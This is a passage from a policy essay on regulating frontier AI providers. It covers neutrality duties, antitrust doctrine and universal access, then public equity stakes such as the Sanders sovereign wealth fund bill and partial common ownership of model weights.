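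Anthropic gave two explanations. A spokesperson said the company was giving priority to "sustainable partnerships" when it allocated capacity. Two days after the notice, co-founder Jared Kaplan said at a conference that it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Critics pointed out that Anthropic also sold Claude Code, which competes with Windsurf. A journalist told Kaplan that many start-ups had concluded that Anthropic could cut them off too if they became competitors.

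Ramzanali and Rajan believe that their rule would have stopped Anthropic from singling out Windsurf. They are probably right as far as capacity is concerned. A provider short of computing capacity can reduce every customer's share, and the sample statute would specifically forbid Anthropic from protecting Claude Code at Windsurf's expense. Capacity alone doesn't explain why Anthropic singled out a customer that OpenAI was about to buy.

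Kaplan's reason is harder to dismiss. Anthropic could argue that a company about to join its main competitor is not "similarly situated" to other customers, because OpenAI could use Windsurf to study Claude's answers and train its own models on them. But OpenAI could have bought access to Claude under another name, and a contract can forbid that kind of training without cutting off programmers. Anthropic also cut Windsurf off while it was still independent, because of a planned takeover that later collapsed. Google then hired Windsurf's chief executive and other leaders in a $2.4 billion agreement, and Cognition, another coding company, bought the rest of the business.

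The episode shows how little warning a customer may get. A rule requiring, say, 90 days' notice would have prevented much of the harm without settling whether a company must sell to its competitors. Windsurf offered other companies' models and survived, and it later used Claude again for its default model, so the episode doesn't show that providers can destroy any customer they like.

In January 2026 Anthropic reportedly restricted xAI's use of Claude through the coding tool Cursor. Ramzanali and Rajan regard this as an abuse too, because Anthropic was blocking its customer's customer. But xAI trains its own frontier models, so Anthropic had a better reason to worry about distillation than it did with Windsurf.

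### Discrimination that customers can't see

A provider can harm a competitor without cutting it off. Besanson and Celani argue in *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) that a company which both sells a model and makes applications is more likely to give its competitors slower answers, more errors, tighter limits or later access to new features. Its published prices would stay the same for everyone. Each difference might be small, but users of a coding tool notice delays and may switch to the provider's own product.

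In a similar case reported by Ramzanali and Rajan, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found that a large cloud provider had given a start-up lower priority for scarce chips in order to serve its partner, an AI developer. Besanson and Celani report no measurements of model providers, so their work does not show how common such treatment is.

One proposal is for an auditor to check whether a provider gives its own application faster service than its customers receive. The auditor would send similar requests through the application and through an ordinary customer's account, with the same region, load and level of service, and compare the delays that only the slowest 5% or 1% of requests exceed. A gap of more than 15% that lasted for a week would need an explanation. For example, if 5% of requests took longer than 4 seconds in the provider's own coding agent and longer than 4.8 seconds in a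 competitor's, the gap would be 20%.

The provider might have a good explanation for the gap. For example, its application may run in the same building as the model, so messages travel a shorter distance. The auditor would try to separate such effects from deliberate favouritism. A provider could also keep the gap at 14% indefinitely, so a regulator would need to look at long-term patterns as well as the threshold. The test doesn't require the weights or users' private data, so it is much less intrusive than most inspections of AI companies.

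Besanson and Celani would impose neutrality only on providers that many applications depend on, that perform better than close substitutes and that compete with their own customers. This would spare start-ups, but a provider could spend years disputing whether it met the conditions. A revenue threshold would be cruder but much quicker to apply.

### The essential-facilities route

Antitrust law once seemed to offer similar protection without a new statute. In the 1970s the telephone company MCI built long-distance lines, but its customers could make calls only if AT&T connected those lines to its local networks. AT&T refused some of the connections. In *MCI v. AT&T* (1983), a federal appeals court held that a company must share an essential facility if:

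1. a monopolist controls the facility;
2. a competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it;
3. the monopolist denies the competitor its use;
4. it is feasible for the monopolist to provide access.

Anthropic denied Windsurf access that it had previously provided, so Windsurf could have met the last two conditions. It would have had more trouble with the first, since even Menlo Ventures' estimate of Anthropic's market share, 40%, is well below what courts normally consider a monopoly. A start-up can't afford to duplicate a frontier model, but it can rent a similar one from another company.

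The Supreme Court has since made these cases harder to win. Local telephone companies were required by law to share their networks, and in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) an AT&T customer complained that Verizon had deliberately delayed competitors' orders. The Court held that the alleged delay did not violate antitrust law, reasoning that forced sharing can discourage companies from building valuable facilities and that judges are poorly suited to setting the terms. It also said it had never recognised the essential-facilities doctrine, but did not expressly reject it.

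In *Pacific Bell v. linkLine* (2009), internet providers complained that AT&T charged them so much for wholesale connections, and its own retail customers so little, that they could not compete. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because AT&T had no antitrust duty to sell to them. An AI company without such a duty could presumably charge developers of competing applications high prices while selling its own application cheaply.

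A weak neutrality statute might leave customers worse off than no statute, if judges took it as a reason to reject antitrust claims. In *Trinko*, the Court thought antitrust was less necessary because a regulator already had the power to order sharing. Congress can include a clause preserving antitrust claims, but the telephone law in *Trinko* contained a similar clause and the plaintiff still lost.

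### Why regulators may need a new law

In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the FCC's net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful traffic. The FCC can impose such duties on telecommunications services but not on "information services", and the court held that broadband is an information service. The court did not have to defer to the FCC's reading of the statute because of the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*.

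Applying the same statute to AI would be even harder. It defines an information service as one that offers a capability for "generating, acquiring, storing, transforming, processing" or retrieving information through telecommunications, which describes a chatbot better than a broadband line. The ruling suggests that an agency will probably lose if it tries to impose neutrality on AI companies under a law from the 1930s or 1990s, but it doesn't prevent Congress from imposing neutrality itself.

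The FTC has broader powers over "unfair methods of competition", but its power to make general rules about them is also in doubt. In 2024 a Texas judge struck down its ban on non-compete agreements, partly on the grounds that it had no such power, and the agency dropped its appeal the following year. Ramzanali and Rajan also expect an FTC rule to end up in court. Voluntary neutrality would avoid litigation, but a company could abandon it as soon as it became inconvenient.

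States may be able to act sooner than Congress. California passed its own net neutrality law in 2018, after the FCC repealed an earlier set of federal rules, and another appeals court allowed it to stand. State laws could help customers in the meantime, but companies would then have to follow different rules in different states.

### Access as a right

Universal service is meant for people neutrality doesn't reach because they can't pay or live where serving them is unprofitable. In a speech on access to digital networks, Frischmann (2026) describes such policies as a way to close gaps in access for rural, remote and poorer users. The policies began with the telephone and spread to broadband, and Frischmann expects them to extend to AI next.

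In *Access to Generative AI*, in the legal magazine Lawfare, Reslan, Malfacini and Chen (2026) consider when access to a technology changes from a privilege to a right. They suggest that this often happens when people without the technology can no longer take a meaningful part in society. Many necessities began as luxuries for the rich. On this view, a telephone was a convenience in 1900 but became a necessity once employers and doctors expected everyone to have one.

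This test depends on how society is organised, not on how capable the technology is. A mediocre chatbot would create a right of access if it became the only way to apply for a pension, while a model that proves theorems might not. The test therefore supports a right to adequate AI more easily than a right to the best model. Under this test, governments could instead make sure that people can still apply for a pension without AI.

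Some support for a right to AI comes from companies that would benefit from it. In *To get AI right, it should be a right*, Lehane (2025) warns that railways, electricity and the internet left deep inequalities, and wants governments to address access to AI from the start. Lehane is OpenAI's head of policy, and a publicly funded right to AI would bring OpenAI more customers. That is a good reason to ask who would pay, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

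Telephone companies pay into a federal fund and usually pass the cost on to their customers. The charge has grown to more than a third of the companies' interstate and international telecommunications revenue, partly because that revenue has shrunk. Outside tribal lands, the fund's Lifeline programme takes up to $9.25 a month off a poor household's phone or internet bill. At Claude Opus 4.8's price of $25 per million output tokens, $9.25 would buy about 370,000 tokens, or very roughly 280,000 words. That is plenty for questions about homework and benefits, but an agent that writes software could use it up in a day.

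The former FCC chairman Tom Wheeler, in *The AI revolution threatens a 'token divide'*, warns that falling prices alone won't close the gap in access. A small law firm can still lose to larger rivals with a better assistant, and a job applicant with last year's model can lose to someone with this year's. A subsidy for a fixed number of tokens wouldn't remove that disadvantage, though it would give everyone a minimum level of access.

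Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has proposed an auction to spread the benefits of advanced AI widely. Frazier, in *To Avoid a Tokenocracy, Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems*, objects that an auction doesn't guarantee anyone a share, and wants Congress to guarantee one. Frazier draws a comparison with rural Americans, who waited decades for electricity. The comparison is imperfect, because electricity required a line to each farm, whereas anyone with an internet connection can already use a chatbot. People without a connection need broadband first.

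### Capture, entrenchment and investment

Critics of utility regulation often argue that regulators end up serving the companies they regulate. The history of American airlines supports this view. From 1938 to 1978, the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between states and what they could charge, and it admitted no new major airlines. Pacific Southwest Airlines, which was outside the Board's control because it flew only within California, often charged about half as much as regulated airlines for flights of similar length.

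Sitaraman replies that people mistake some of utility law's goals for capture. The law was meant to help industries grow as well as to prevent abuses, so it is no surprise that businesses sometimes benefited. That is fair for railways and electricity grids, but it doesn't justify the airline fares. A better reply is that the Board protected the airlines mainly by controlling entry and prices. A neutrality rule controls neither, so a captured regulator could still ignore complaints but would have less to offer the companies, because it couldn't keep new competitors out.

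Large companies may still welcome regulation that small ones can't afford. AT&T invited regulation in the early twentieth century and then kept its dominance for decades. OpenAI's Sam Altman has said he expects intelligence to become "a utility like electricity or water", though he may have been describing how people will buy AI rather than inviting regulation. A revenue threshold would exempt most new companies from the duties. Congress could also make the duties expire after, say, seven years, so that their supporters would have to show they were still necessary.

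Companies may also invest less in models if they must share the benefits with competing applications. Narechania and Sitaraman answer that investors also avoid start-ups that a dominant platform could easily crush, and they credit similar rules for telephone networks with helping internet businesses to grow. Their argument concerns innovation in applications, so it doesn't fully answer the worry about investment in models. But a neutral provider can still charge all its customers a profitable price, and it loses only the extra profit it would have made by weakening some of them.

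Research on earlier investment booms gives some support to regulation. In *Who Will Benefit from GenAI Infrastructure?* (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Chen & Kshirsagar on Who Will Benefit from GenAI Infrastructure*, 2026), Chen and Kshirsagar find that societies gained from such booms when the assets outlasted the companies that built them and regulation stopped a few owners from taking most of the gains made by the businesses that used them. Utility duties could satisfy the second condition, but weights hardly satisfy the first. A bankrupt AI company's model would be out of date within two years, whereas trains could use a bankrupt railway's tracks for a century. The power lines and buildings might last longer than the model.

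### What utility duties leave out

The law professor Julie Cohen, in *Public Utility for What?*, accepts that utility law is good at widening access and controlling dominant suppliers, and thinks applying it to data centres and computing power is "surely" a good idea. But the traditional tools do little to regulate what goes into a service or how companies design it. A rule that gives every household electricity on fair terms doesn't determine whether the power comes from coal or sunlight, so governments needed separate environmental laws for that.

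For AI, the neglected input is training data. Cohen argues that models learned from an internet that platforms had designed to collect personal data and hold people's attention, and that this contributes to false and antisocial answers. Equal access would give everyone the same flawed model. Cohen's account of where the flaws come from is open to dispute, since developers also filter their data and correct models after pretraining. But utility law has this limit even if Cohen is wrong, because a provider can treat all customers neutrally whatever data it used for training.

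Cohen also warns that regulation can make a poor design permanent. Some of the strongest opposition to cleaner energy has come from electricity companies protected by existing rules. AI companies would have a similar reason to resist methods that need less computing power if a regulator guaranteed them a return on today's data centres. This is another argument for neutrality without price regulation, because neutrality doesn't guarantee a return.

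Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025) argues that foundation models share enough features with electrical infrastructure to justify similar regulation. It also warns that new models may help novices make biological weapons. Utility law is poorly suited to that danger because it developed to stop companies from excluding people, and preventing misuse sometimes requires companies to do so.

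### Rationing Juniper

Suppose that Juniper's developer can supply 100 units of computing at the busiest time of day and that four users together request 125. The developer's own medical assistant would use 60, and a competing start-up's assistant, which also runs on Juniper, would use 50. A hospital requests 10 for its emergency department. The other 5 units requested would go to an account that has spent the afternoon asking how to break into a power company's control system.

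The developer may immediately suspend an account suspected of being used to attack a power company. Innkeepers could always turn away dangerous guests, and a wrongful suspension does less harm than a blackout. But the account might belong to a security firm that the power company has hired to test its defences, so the developer should explain the suspension and review it quickly. It should also apply the same standard to its own staff and partners. Otherwise it could use safety as an excuse to cut off competitors. Charging a suspected attacker more would be pointless because it wouldn't make an attack less dangerous.

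The other three users still want 120 units. The developer could offer every hospital a priority service for urgent medical work on the same terms, and give the emergency department its full 10 units. That leaves 90 units for two assistants that want 110, enough for about 82% of each request. A neutral developer would give its own assistant 49 units and the start-up's 41. If it served its own assistant in full, the start-up would get only 30 units, or 60% of what it wanted. Ramzanali and Rajan's statute forbids this kind of favouritism.

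| User | Refuse? | Slow down? | Charge more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own assistant | Not applicable | Yes, as much as the start-up's | Same price as the start-up, at least in the accounts |
| Competing start-up | Only for a breach such as non-payment | Yes, as much as the developer's own | Only if it costs more to serve |
| Hospital | No, if it pays and follows the rules | Routine work only | Yes, for a priority service open to similar hospitals |
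| Suspected attacker | Yes, with a prompt review | Yes, during milder checks | No |

The developer might prefer to raise the price until demand falls to 100 units. Crowcroft and colleagues object to leaving scarce AI capacity to whoever can pay most, because richer users would get privileged access while everyone else got worse service. They suggest scheduling work based on system load. The hospital could then process its billing records at night, when there is spare capacity, and use its daytime capacity for emergency requests.

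A higher price would also affect the two assistants differently. If the price rose from $5 to $8 per million tokens, the start-up would pay the extra $3 to its competitor, while the developer's assistant would pay it to its own parent company. The developer loses an $8 sale whenever it uses capacity itself, which should lead it to treat both alike, but it might accept that loss for a year to drive the start-up out of business. A regulator could guard against this by requiring separate accounts and checking that the developer's assistant would still make a profit if it really paid $8.

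The start-up's position would change if it began training its own model on Juniper's answers. Most developers forbid this, and although the ban formally applies to every customer, only competitors are likely to want to break it. The sample statute doesn't settle whether such a ban is reasonable. Allowing it would let a developer protect its investment, but would also provide a ready-made reason to cut off a competitor. If the ban is ruled unreasonable, developers may offer their best models to fewer customers, or to none.

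## Public shares in AI companies and in models

Utility duties can make a company treat its customers fairly, but its shareholders still keep the profits and its managers still decide what to build. Proposals for a public stake would change one or both of these. The proposed stakes range from 5% to 50% of a company, and the proposals differ even more in what the public could do with its share.

### Income, votes and control of the weights

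A public stake can carry income from a company's profits, votes on its decisions, and control of its model weights, and each can exist without the others. Non-voting shares pay dividends but carry no votes. The "golden share" that the Trump administration took in US Steel in 2025 pays nothing but lets the government veto decisions such as moving the headquarters.

Neither kind of share gives its holder the weights. But a shareholder with enough votes can choose the directors, who can order the staff to publish, withhold or delete the weights. Governments can also control how a company uses its weights without owning any shares. *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, by the law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz, mentions that directives from the executive branch forced Anthropic to take its Fable model offline abruptly in 2026.

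### Whom the Sanders bill covers

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the US Senate on June 18, 2026. The bill would require AI companies to pay a one-time tax in their own shares instead of cash, an idea it adopts from *Sharing the Algorithm*, a law journal article by Bearer-Friend and Polcz.

The tax would apply to any corporation or partnership that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, AI services or advanced robotics. "AI services" means developing, distributing or selling a model that took at least 10^25 calculations to train, a threshold that the Treasury would adjust every year. GPT-6 Astra is estimated to have taken about 94 times as many calculations to train.

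The other categories reach far beyond companies that train models. Chips, computers and networking equipment count if they will go into an AI data centre. Advanced robotics includes any machine that uses AI to do commercial or industrial work with some independence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) reports that the bill would cover Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft and SpaceX as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. A maker of warehouse robots could lose half its equity even if it had never trained a language model. The claim that AI companies built their models from everyone's writing is a weak justification for that.

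### How the bill counts to 50%

A 50% tax on shares could mean two different things. If a company with 100 shares issued new ones equal to half of those, the government would own 50 shares out of 150, or only a third. The bill avoids this by setting the tax so that the Treasury holds half of all the equity "immediately after the tax has been paid". The company therefore has to issue 100 new shares, as American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* also calculates. To give the public a fraction *s* of a company with *N* shares, the company must issue

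new shares = *N* × *s* ÷ (1 − *s*)

For a 50% stake that equals *N*, and for a 5% stake it is about 5.3 new shares for every 100.

The existing owners would keep all their shares but own half as much of the company. The company would have to issue the same proportion of every class of share, so founders could not keep control through shares with extra votes, such as the ten-vote shares that Google's founders hold. Buying back shares beforehand would not reduce the tax.

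Calling the tax "one-time" is a little misleading, because it applies again whenever a company issues more shares, including shares it gives to employees. For each new share, the company must issue another to the Treasury, which makes raising money more expensive.

### The seven commissioners

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI, inside the Treasury Department, would cast the public's votes. The president would appoint its seven members with the Senate's consent, choosing four from lists submitted by the Senate majority leader and three from lists submitted by the speaker of the House. Five seats would be reserved for people with backgrounds in labour, fund management, AI, privacy, and public safety or national security, one each. No more than four members could belong to the same party.

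The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders describes the lists as bipartisan, but the text doesn't guarantee that. If one party controlled both chambers, its leaders would write all the lists, but would have to consult the other party's senior committee members about five of the seats.

The commission would put as many directors on each company's board as its votes allowed. Those directors would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even if this cost the company money, and shareholders could not sue them for it. Profit is not on the list, although the public's dividend would depend on it.

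A commission that held half the votes in an AI company and always used them would usually win, because many small shareholders never vote. According to The Financial Express' *Three ways Trump could get a stake in AI firms*, Bearer-Friend said that taxing companies in shares would not give the government a controlling stake. That is formally correct, since the private shareholders could block the commission by all voting together.

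Under the bill, the public would own half of the company that owns the weights, but nothing in it transfers the weights themselves or requires the company to publish, preserve or share them.

### Separating AI from other business

Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to split. After that, an AI company could not run or finance a non-AI business, share a director with one or be owned by one. Google, for example, would have to separate its models from its search engine, which uses them to answer questions. Axios compares this with trying to separate a company's online business from its offline business in 1998.

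The rule could also force Amazon and Google to sell their shares in Anthropic, because it forbids any entity with another business from holding an AI company. The bill doesn't define "held", so it is unclear whether a minority stake counts.

The bill calls this split "structural separation", but it is nearly the opposite of the separation Narechania and Sitaraman favour. They would stop cloud companies from owning models, whereas the bill treats chips, data centres and models as one kind of business and would let a single company own all three.

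### Where the dividend would come from

Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. A 5% payout would be $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of roughly 342 million Americans, so the arithmetic supports the promise of more than $1,000. That amount depends on how the bill calculates the 50% stake. The estimate implies that the companies are worth about $14 trillion together, and a one-third stake would pay each person only about $680.

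Finding the cash would be harder. The bill only authorises Congress to spend 5% of the fund's average value each year, less its running costs, and Congress could choose health care, education or housing over direct payments. The bill also bars any payout that would require the fund to sell shares, so the cash would have to come from company dividends. Private owners would receive as much as the public, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion for the fund to receive $350 billion. Many fast-growing technology companies pay out less than 1% of their value each year, or nothing. At 1%, the fund would receive $70 billion, about $200 a person.

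Axios reads the bill as banning all sales, but the text seems to let the commission sell shares. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect regular sales and think the stake is so large that the fund would keep its influence. It would do so only for a while, because if the fund sold 5% of its shares every year and the companies issued no new ones, its stake would fall from 50% to about 30% in ten years.

According to the press release, if AI companies lost value, the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but people who relied on the dividend would still lose income. By the bill's figures, Alaska's oil-funded dividend to residents fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,312 in 2023.

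### How the fund would differ from Norway's and Alaska's

People's Policy Project (2018) defines sovereign wealth funds as pools of investments that a government owns and uses for the benefit of society as a whole. There are more than 100 of them in 67 countries, according to the bill. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that the funds in Norway and Alaska came from resources those governments already owned or controlled (Leddy, in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*). Someone who accepts the inheritance argument will answer that the public already has a claim on what the models learned.

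Norway invests its oil money in thousands of companies abroad, and Alaska's fund is also widely diversified, so neither depends mainly on oil companies. Sanders's fund would consist almost entirely of AI shares, which is risky. But there is a good reason to accept some of that risk. If AI takes many people's jobs, AI companies will probably be very profitable, so the dividend will be largest when people most need it. A diversified fund would provide less of this insurance.

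### What OpenAI, Anthropic and the Trump administration propose

OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund in policy ideas released on April 6, 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). The fund would invest in AI companies and in other businesses that adopt AI, and every citizen would have a stake in it. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial* criticizes the mechanisms as vague. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

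A more definite plan emerged in July, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of its shares. Sam Altman wanted every leading American developer to give the same percentage to a fund modelled on Alaska's. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* puts OpenAI's contribution at $42.6 billion, at its valuation of $852 billion. Paying out 5% of that each year would give each American about $6. Even if all the companies in Sanders's estimate contributed 5% of their shares, the yearly payout would be about $100 per person.

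Anthropic favours putting shares in individual accounts before considering a national fund. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that, if unemployment reached about 5%, the government would let more people have tax-favoured investment accounts and let those accounts hold stakes in AI companies. Existing accounts of this kind can hold only index funds. Anthropic mentions sovereign wealth funds and equity-sharing only as measures that might be needed if AI caused unprecedented unemployment. The Sanders bill therefore overstates Anthropic's support when it lists the company among industry leaders who back the kind of fund it would create.

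Individual accounts would address the investor Scott Stanford's objection, in the op-ed *Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies' Riches*, that the other proposals leave the shares with the government. RadicalxChange worries about giving shares to individuals, because when Russia did this with state enterprises in the 1990s, well-connected buyers acquired the shares cheaply within weeks. A rule against selling before retirement would prevent that, but a laid-off worker might need the money sooner.

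President Trump said on June 5 that the federal government might take stakes in AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). Later that month he said this would make the American people rich (Hale, *'It would make 'em rich'*, 2026). His administration had already acquired about 10% of Intel in return for federal funding, but Stan (*Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, 2026) found no legal mechanism for doing the same across the AI industry. Trump and Altman have since described a voluntary arrangement, which Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect to produce non-voting shares or contracts that a later administration could cancel. Bearer-Friend and Polcz are defending a rival plan, but the Intel deal supports their prediction, because the government agreed to vote with Intel's board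 on most matters.

| Proposal | Income | Votes | Control of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | Half of any dividends | Half, with seats on the board | Only through the board |
| OpenAI's public wealth fund | Returns on AI and other companies | Not specified | None |
| Reported 5% stake | 5% of any dividends | Not specified, at most about 5% | None |
| Anthropic's accounts | Returns for each account holder | Not specified | None |
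| Partial common ownership, with a public trust | Fees from the operator | None in the company | Trust holds title and sets limits on use |

Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026), in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*, write that public co-ownership of AI "now commands bipartisan consensus". That is true only if proposals as different as a $6 payment and half the seats on the board both count as public co-ownership. As of early December 2026, neither the administration nor any AI company has announced an agreement on a stake. Sanders's bill, S.4825, went to committee the day he introduced it (BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026)) and has not advanced. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027,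 so Sanders would have to introduce it again.

### Partial common ownership of a model

Most of these proposals concern companies, but RadicalxChange proposes partial common ownership of the models themselves. A lab would declare a price for each model it ran above a certain level of capability, and pay a recurring fee to a public fund based on that price. It would also have to sell the model to any buyer who offered the price. Declaring a lower price would reduce the fee but increase the risk of having to sell the model cheaply.

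RadicalxChange would go further and give ownership of the model to a public trust, which would never sell it. The trust would license an operator that had passed a safety review to develop and run the model. The operator would declare a price for the licence, and a more capable operator could take over the licence by paying that price. The trust could limit what any operator did with the model. The public would therefore have income and ultimate control of the weights, but no votes in any company.

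A single buyer can create the threat of a forced sale if it has the money and is willing to buy. Taiwan had a similar system for land from 1954 to 1977, in which only the state could buy at the price an owner had declared.

### When a declared price is honest

Suppose the licence is worth *v* to its operator over the coming year. The operator declares a price *p* and pays a fee of *tp*, where *t* is the fee rate. Let *q*(*p*) be the chance that somebody forces a sale, which falls as the price rises. If there is a sale, the operator gains *p* − *v*, which is a loss if the price was too low. The operator therefore chooses *p* to maximise

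(*p* − *v*)*q*(*p*) − *tp*

Raising the price by a dollar brings in another dollar if there is a sale, which is worth *q*(*p*) on average, and adds *t* to the fee. It also makes a sale slightly less likely. At the best price these effects balance:

*q*(*p*) + (*p* − *v*)*q*′(*p*) = *t*

where *q*′(*p*) is the change in the chance of a sale for each extra dollar. If the operator declares the true value, then *p* − *v* is zero and the equation becomes *t* = *q*(*v*). The declared price is therefore honest when the fee rate equals the chance of a forced sale at the true value. If the fee is lower than that, the operator declares too high a price, and if it is higher, too low a price.

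Suppose that the licence for Juniper, the hypothetical frontier model, is worth $1 billion to its operator. The chance of a forced sale is 50% if the operator states a price of zero, and it falls by 3 percentage points for every $100 million added to the price. At $1 billion the chance is 20%, so with a fee rate of 20% the operator does best by stating the licence's true value.

| Fee rate | Declared price | Chance of a forced sale | Yearly fee |
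|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.25 billion | 12.5% | $62.5 million |
| 20% | $1 billion | 20% | $200 million |
| 35% | $750 million | 27.5% | $262.5 million |

To set the right fee, the trust would need to know *q*, the chance of a sale at the operator's true value, but it would be relying on the declared price to learn that value. It could instead estimate *q* from how often licences are sold, although a handful of frontier models would provide little data. If operators thought nobody would ever force a sale, *q* would be zero and they would declare the lowest price allowed.

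A fee rate that leads the operator to declare the licence's true value can also discourage improvements. Suppose the operator could spend $100 million to make the licence worth $110 million more, a gain of $10 million before fees. At a rate of 20%, an operator that declared the full increase would pay $22 million more in fees, so the work would lose money. Eric Posner and Glen Weyl, who popularised this kind of ownership in their 2018 book *Radical Markets*, recommend a lower rate for this reason.

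The scheme also suits land better than weights. Only one farmer can plant a whole field, whereas many operators can use the same weights at once, and an exclusive licence gives up that advantage. When a licence changed hands, the trust would have to make sure the old operator had deleted its copies. The new operator would receive the weights but not necessarily the engineers who knew how to improve them.

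### Why the highest bidder may be the wrong operator

RadicalxChange raises another doubt about its own scheme, and calls it one of the best arguments against partial common ownership of frontier AI. The person who will pay most for a piece of land usually has a productive use for it, but the company that will pay most for a frontier model is the one that can make the most money from it. RadicalxChange writes that this "may be exactly what we want to restrain".

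Suppose a hospital group values Juniper's licence at $1 billion, and a company that sells addictive chatbot companions values it at $1.5 billion. If the hospital group declares $1 billion, the chatbot company can take the licence. RadicalxChange replies that democratic institutions would decide which uses to permit, and only operators who kept to those uses could compete for the licence. That could exclude the chatbot company. But two operators with the same permitted use may differ in how much they spend on safety, and the one that spends less can afford to bid more. The trust would have to set detailed standards and enforce them, much as a regulator does for a private company.

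### Lost investment

Critics of Sanders's tax worry that companies will invest less if they must give up half their equity. A truly one-time tax on existing companies would have a limited effect on new projects, because investors have already put their money in. But the bill also taxes later share issues.

Suppose that Juniper's developer is worth $200 billion after paying the tax, with half belonging to the public, and that it raises $20 billion by selling shares. It must give the Treasury as many shares as it sells. The company is now worth $220 billion, of which the public owns $110 billion. New investors will buy only if their shares are worth the $20 billion they pay. That leaves $90 billion for the earlier private owners, who had $100 billion before. Half of the new money has in effect gone to the public. The earlier private owners would gain from the sale only if the $20 billion funded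 a project worth more than $40 billion.

AI companies raise money by selling shares. Alphabet, Google's parent company, increased its planned share offerings to $84.75 billion in June 2026, according to The Financial Express. The bill would give companies a strong reason to borrow instead, which would make them more likely to fail in a downturn. Congress could fix this by exempting shares sold for cash, but each sale would then shrink the public's stake.

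The $200 million threshold creates a similar problem for start-ups. An investor who backs one knows that the tax will take half the company if it succeeds. Analysts quoted by The Center Square expect AI companies to move abroad. The bill has rules against existing companies moving their legal home to avoid the tax, but founders could still start their next company in London or Singapore.

The tax would hurt some ordinary Americans whose pension funds own AI shares, a possibility Axios raises. But the richest tenth of households own nearly nine-tenths of American shares, so an equal payment to everyone would leave most people better off as long as the companies kept growing. OpenAI's 5% plan would do far less harm to investment, but it would also give the public much less.

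### Politicised boards

The American Action Forum, a think tank that generally favours free markets, fears that public directors would pursue political goals at the expense of the company and its customers. Suppliers might win contracts through friends in the White House, and private directors might agree to bad decisions for fear of retribution. David Sacks, who formerly led the Trump administration's AI policy, warned that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" (Fortune, 2026).

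Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that the commission's design, which they compare with the Federal Reserve's, would protect it from political pressure. Members would serve five-year terms, the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the commission would publish its votes every quarter. But the Supreme Court has been weakening protections against removal. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), it ruled that presidents must be free to dismiss the head of the federal consumer finance agency. In 2025 it let President Trump remove members of two labour agencies while they challenged their dismissals in court, but said the Federal Reserve was different because it is a uniquely structured, quasi-private body. That exception would be harder to apply to a commission inside the Treasury.

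The fund could also weaken competition, because it would own half of every leading AI company. If OpenAI and Anthropic both raised their prices, the fund would profit from both. Index funds legally own shares in many competing companies, so American Action Forum goes too far in calling common ownership of this kind generally illegal. The law instead restricts one person from serving as a director of two competitors. The economists José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu estimated in 2018 that common ownership had raised American air fares by 3–7%, though others dispute their method. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate competitors, but a regulator would struggle to detect coordination when all the public directors have the same goals. Non-voting shares would reduce this danger as well as the political one.

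### A regulator that profits from what it regulates

A government that owns AI shares loses money when it restricts AI. If regulators blocked a dangerous model and the companies in Sanders's estimate lost a tenth of their value, the fund would lose $700 billion and the yearly payment would fall by about $100 a person. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) raises the same concern about the 5% stake, which would give the government a financial interest in whether it limits an OpenAI release. The companies may see this as an advantage. The subtitle of *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may be seeking insurance against regulation. Altman's talks with the administration became public days after Washington had delayed the release of GPT-5.6.

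The government already takes 21% of corporate profits in tax and still regulates the companies that pay it, so owning shares in AI companies would not necessarily stop it from regulating them. A 5% stake would add little to its financial interest in their profits, but a 50% stake would add a great deal, especially if voters received a cheque every year and could see which decisions reduced it.

Norway shows one way to limit the conflict. Its state owns about two-thirds of the oil company Equinor, but separate agencies regulate safety, and its wealth fund invests only abroad. An American fund could gradually sell its AI shares and buy other shares. That would weaken regulators' interest in AI profits, but the fund would lose its votes and its insurance against job losses. Sanders wants the votes so that the public can block harmful decisions, but a law that sets safety rules could do that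 without any shares.

### A public paid to stop objecting

At a RadicalxChange discussion of these proposals, participants worried that people who received payments as part-owners of AI might stop objecting to how companies used it. The same essay also presents this as a benefit, because part-ownership gives the public a reason to support AI rather than only resent it. Both effects are likely, and they are hard to separate. Accepting a nearby data centre in return for a yearly payment may be a fair bargain, but ignoring harm to other people for the same reason is not.

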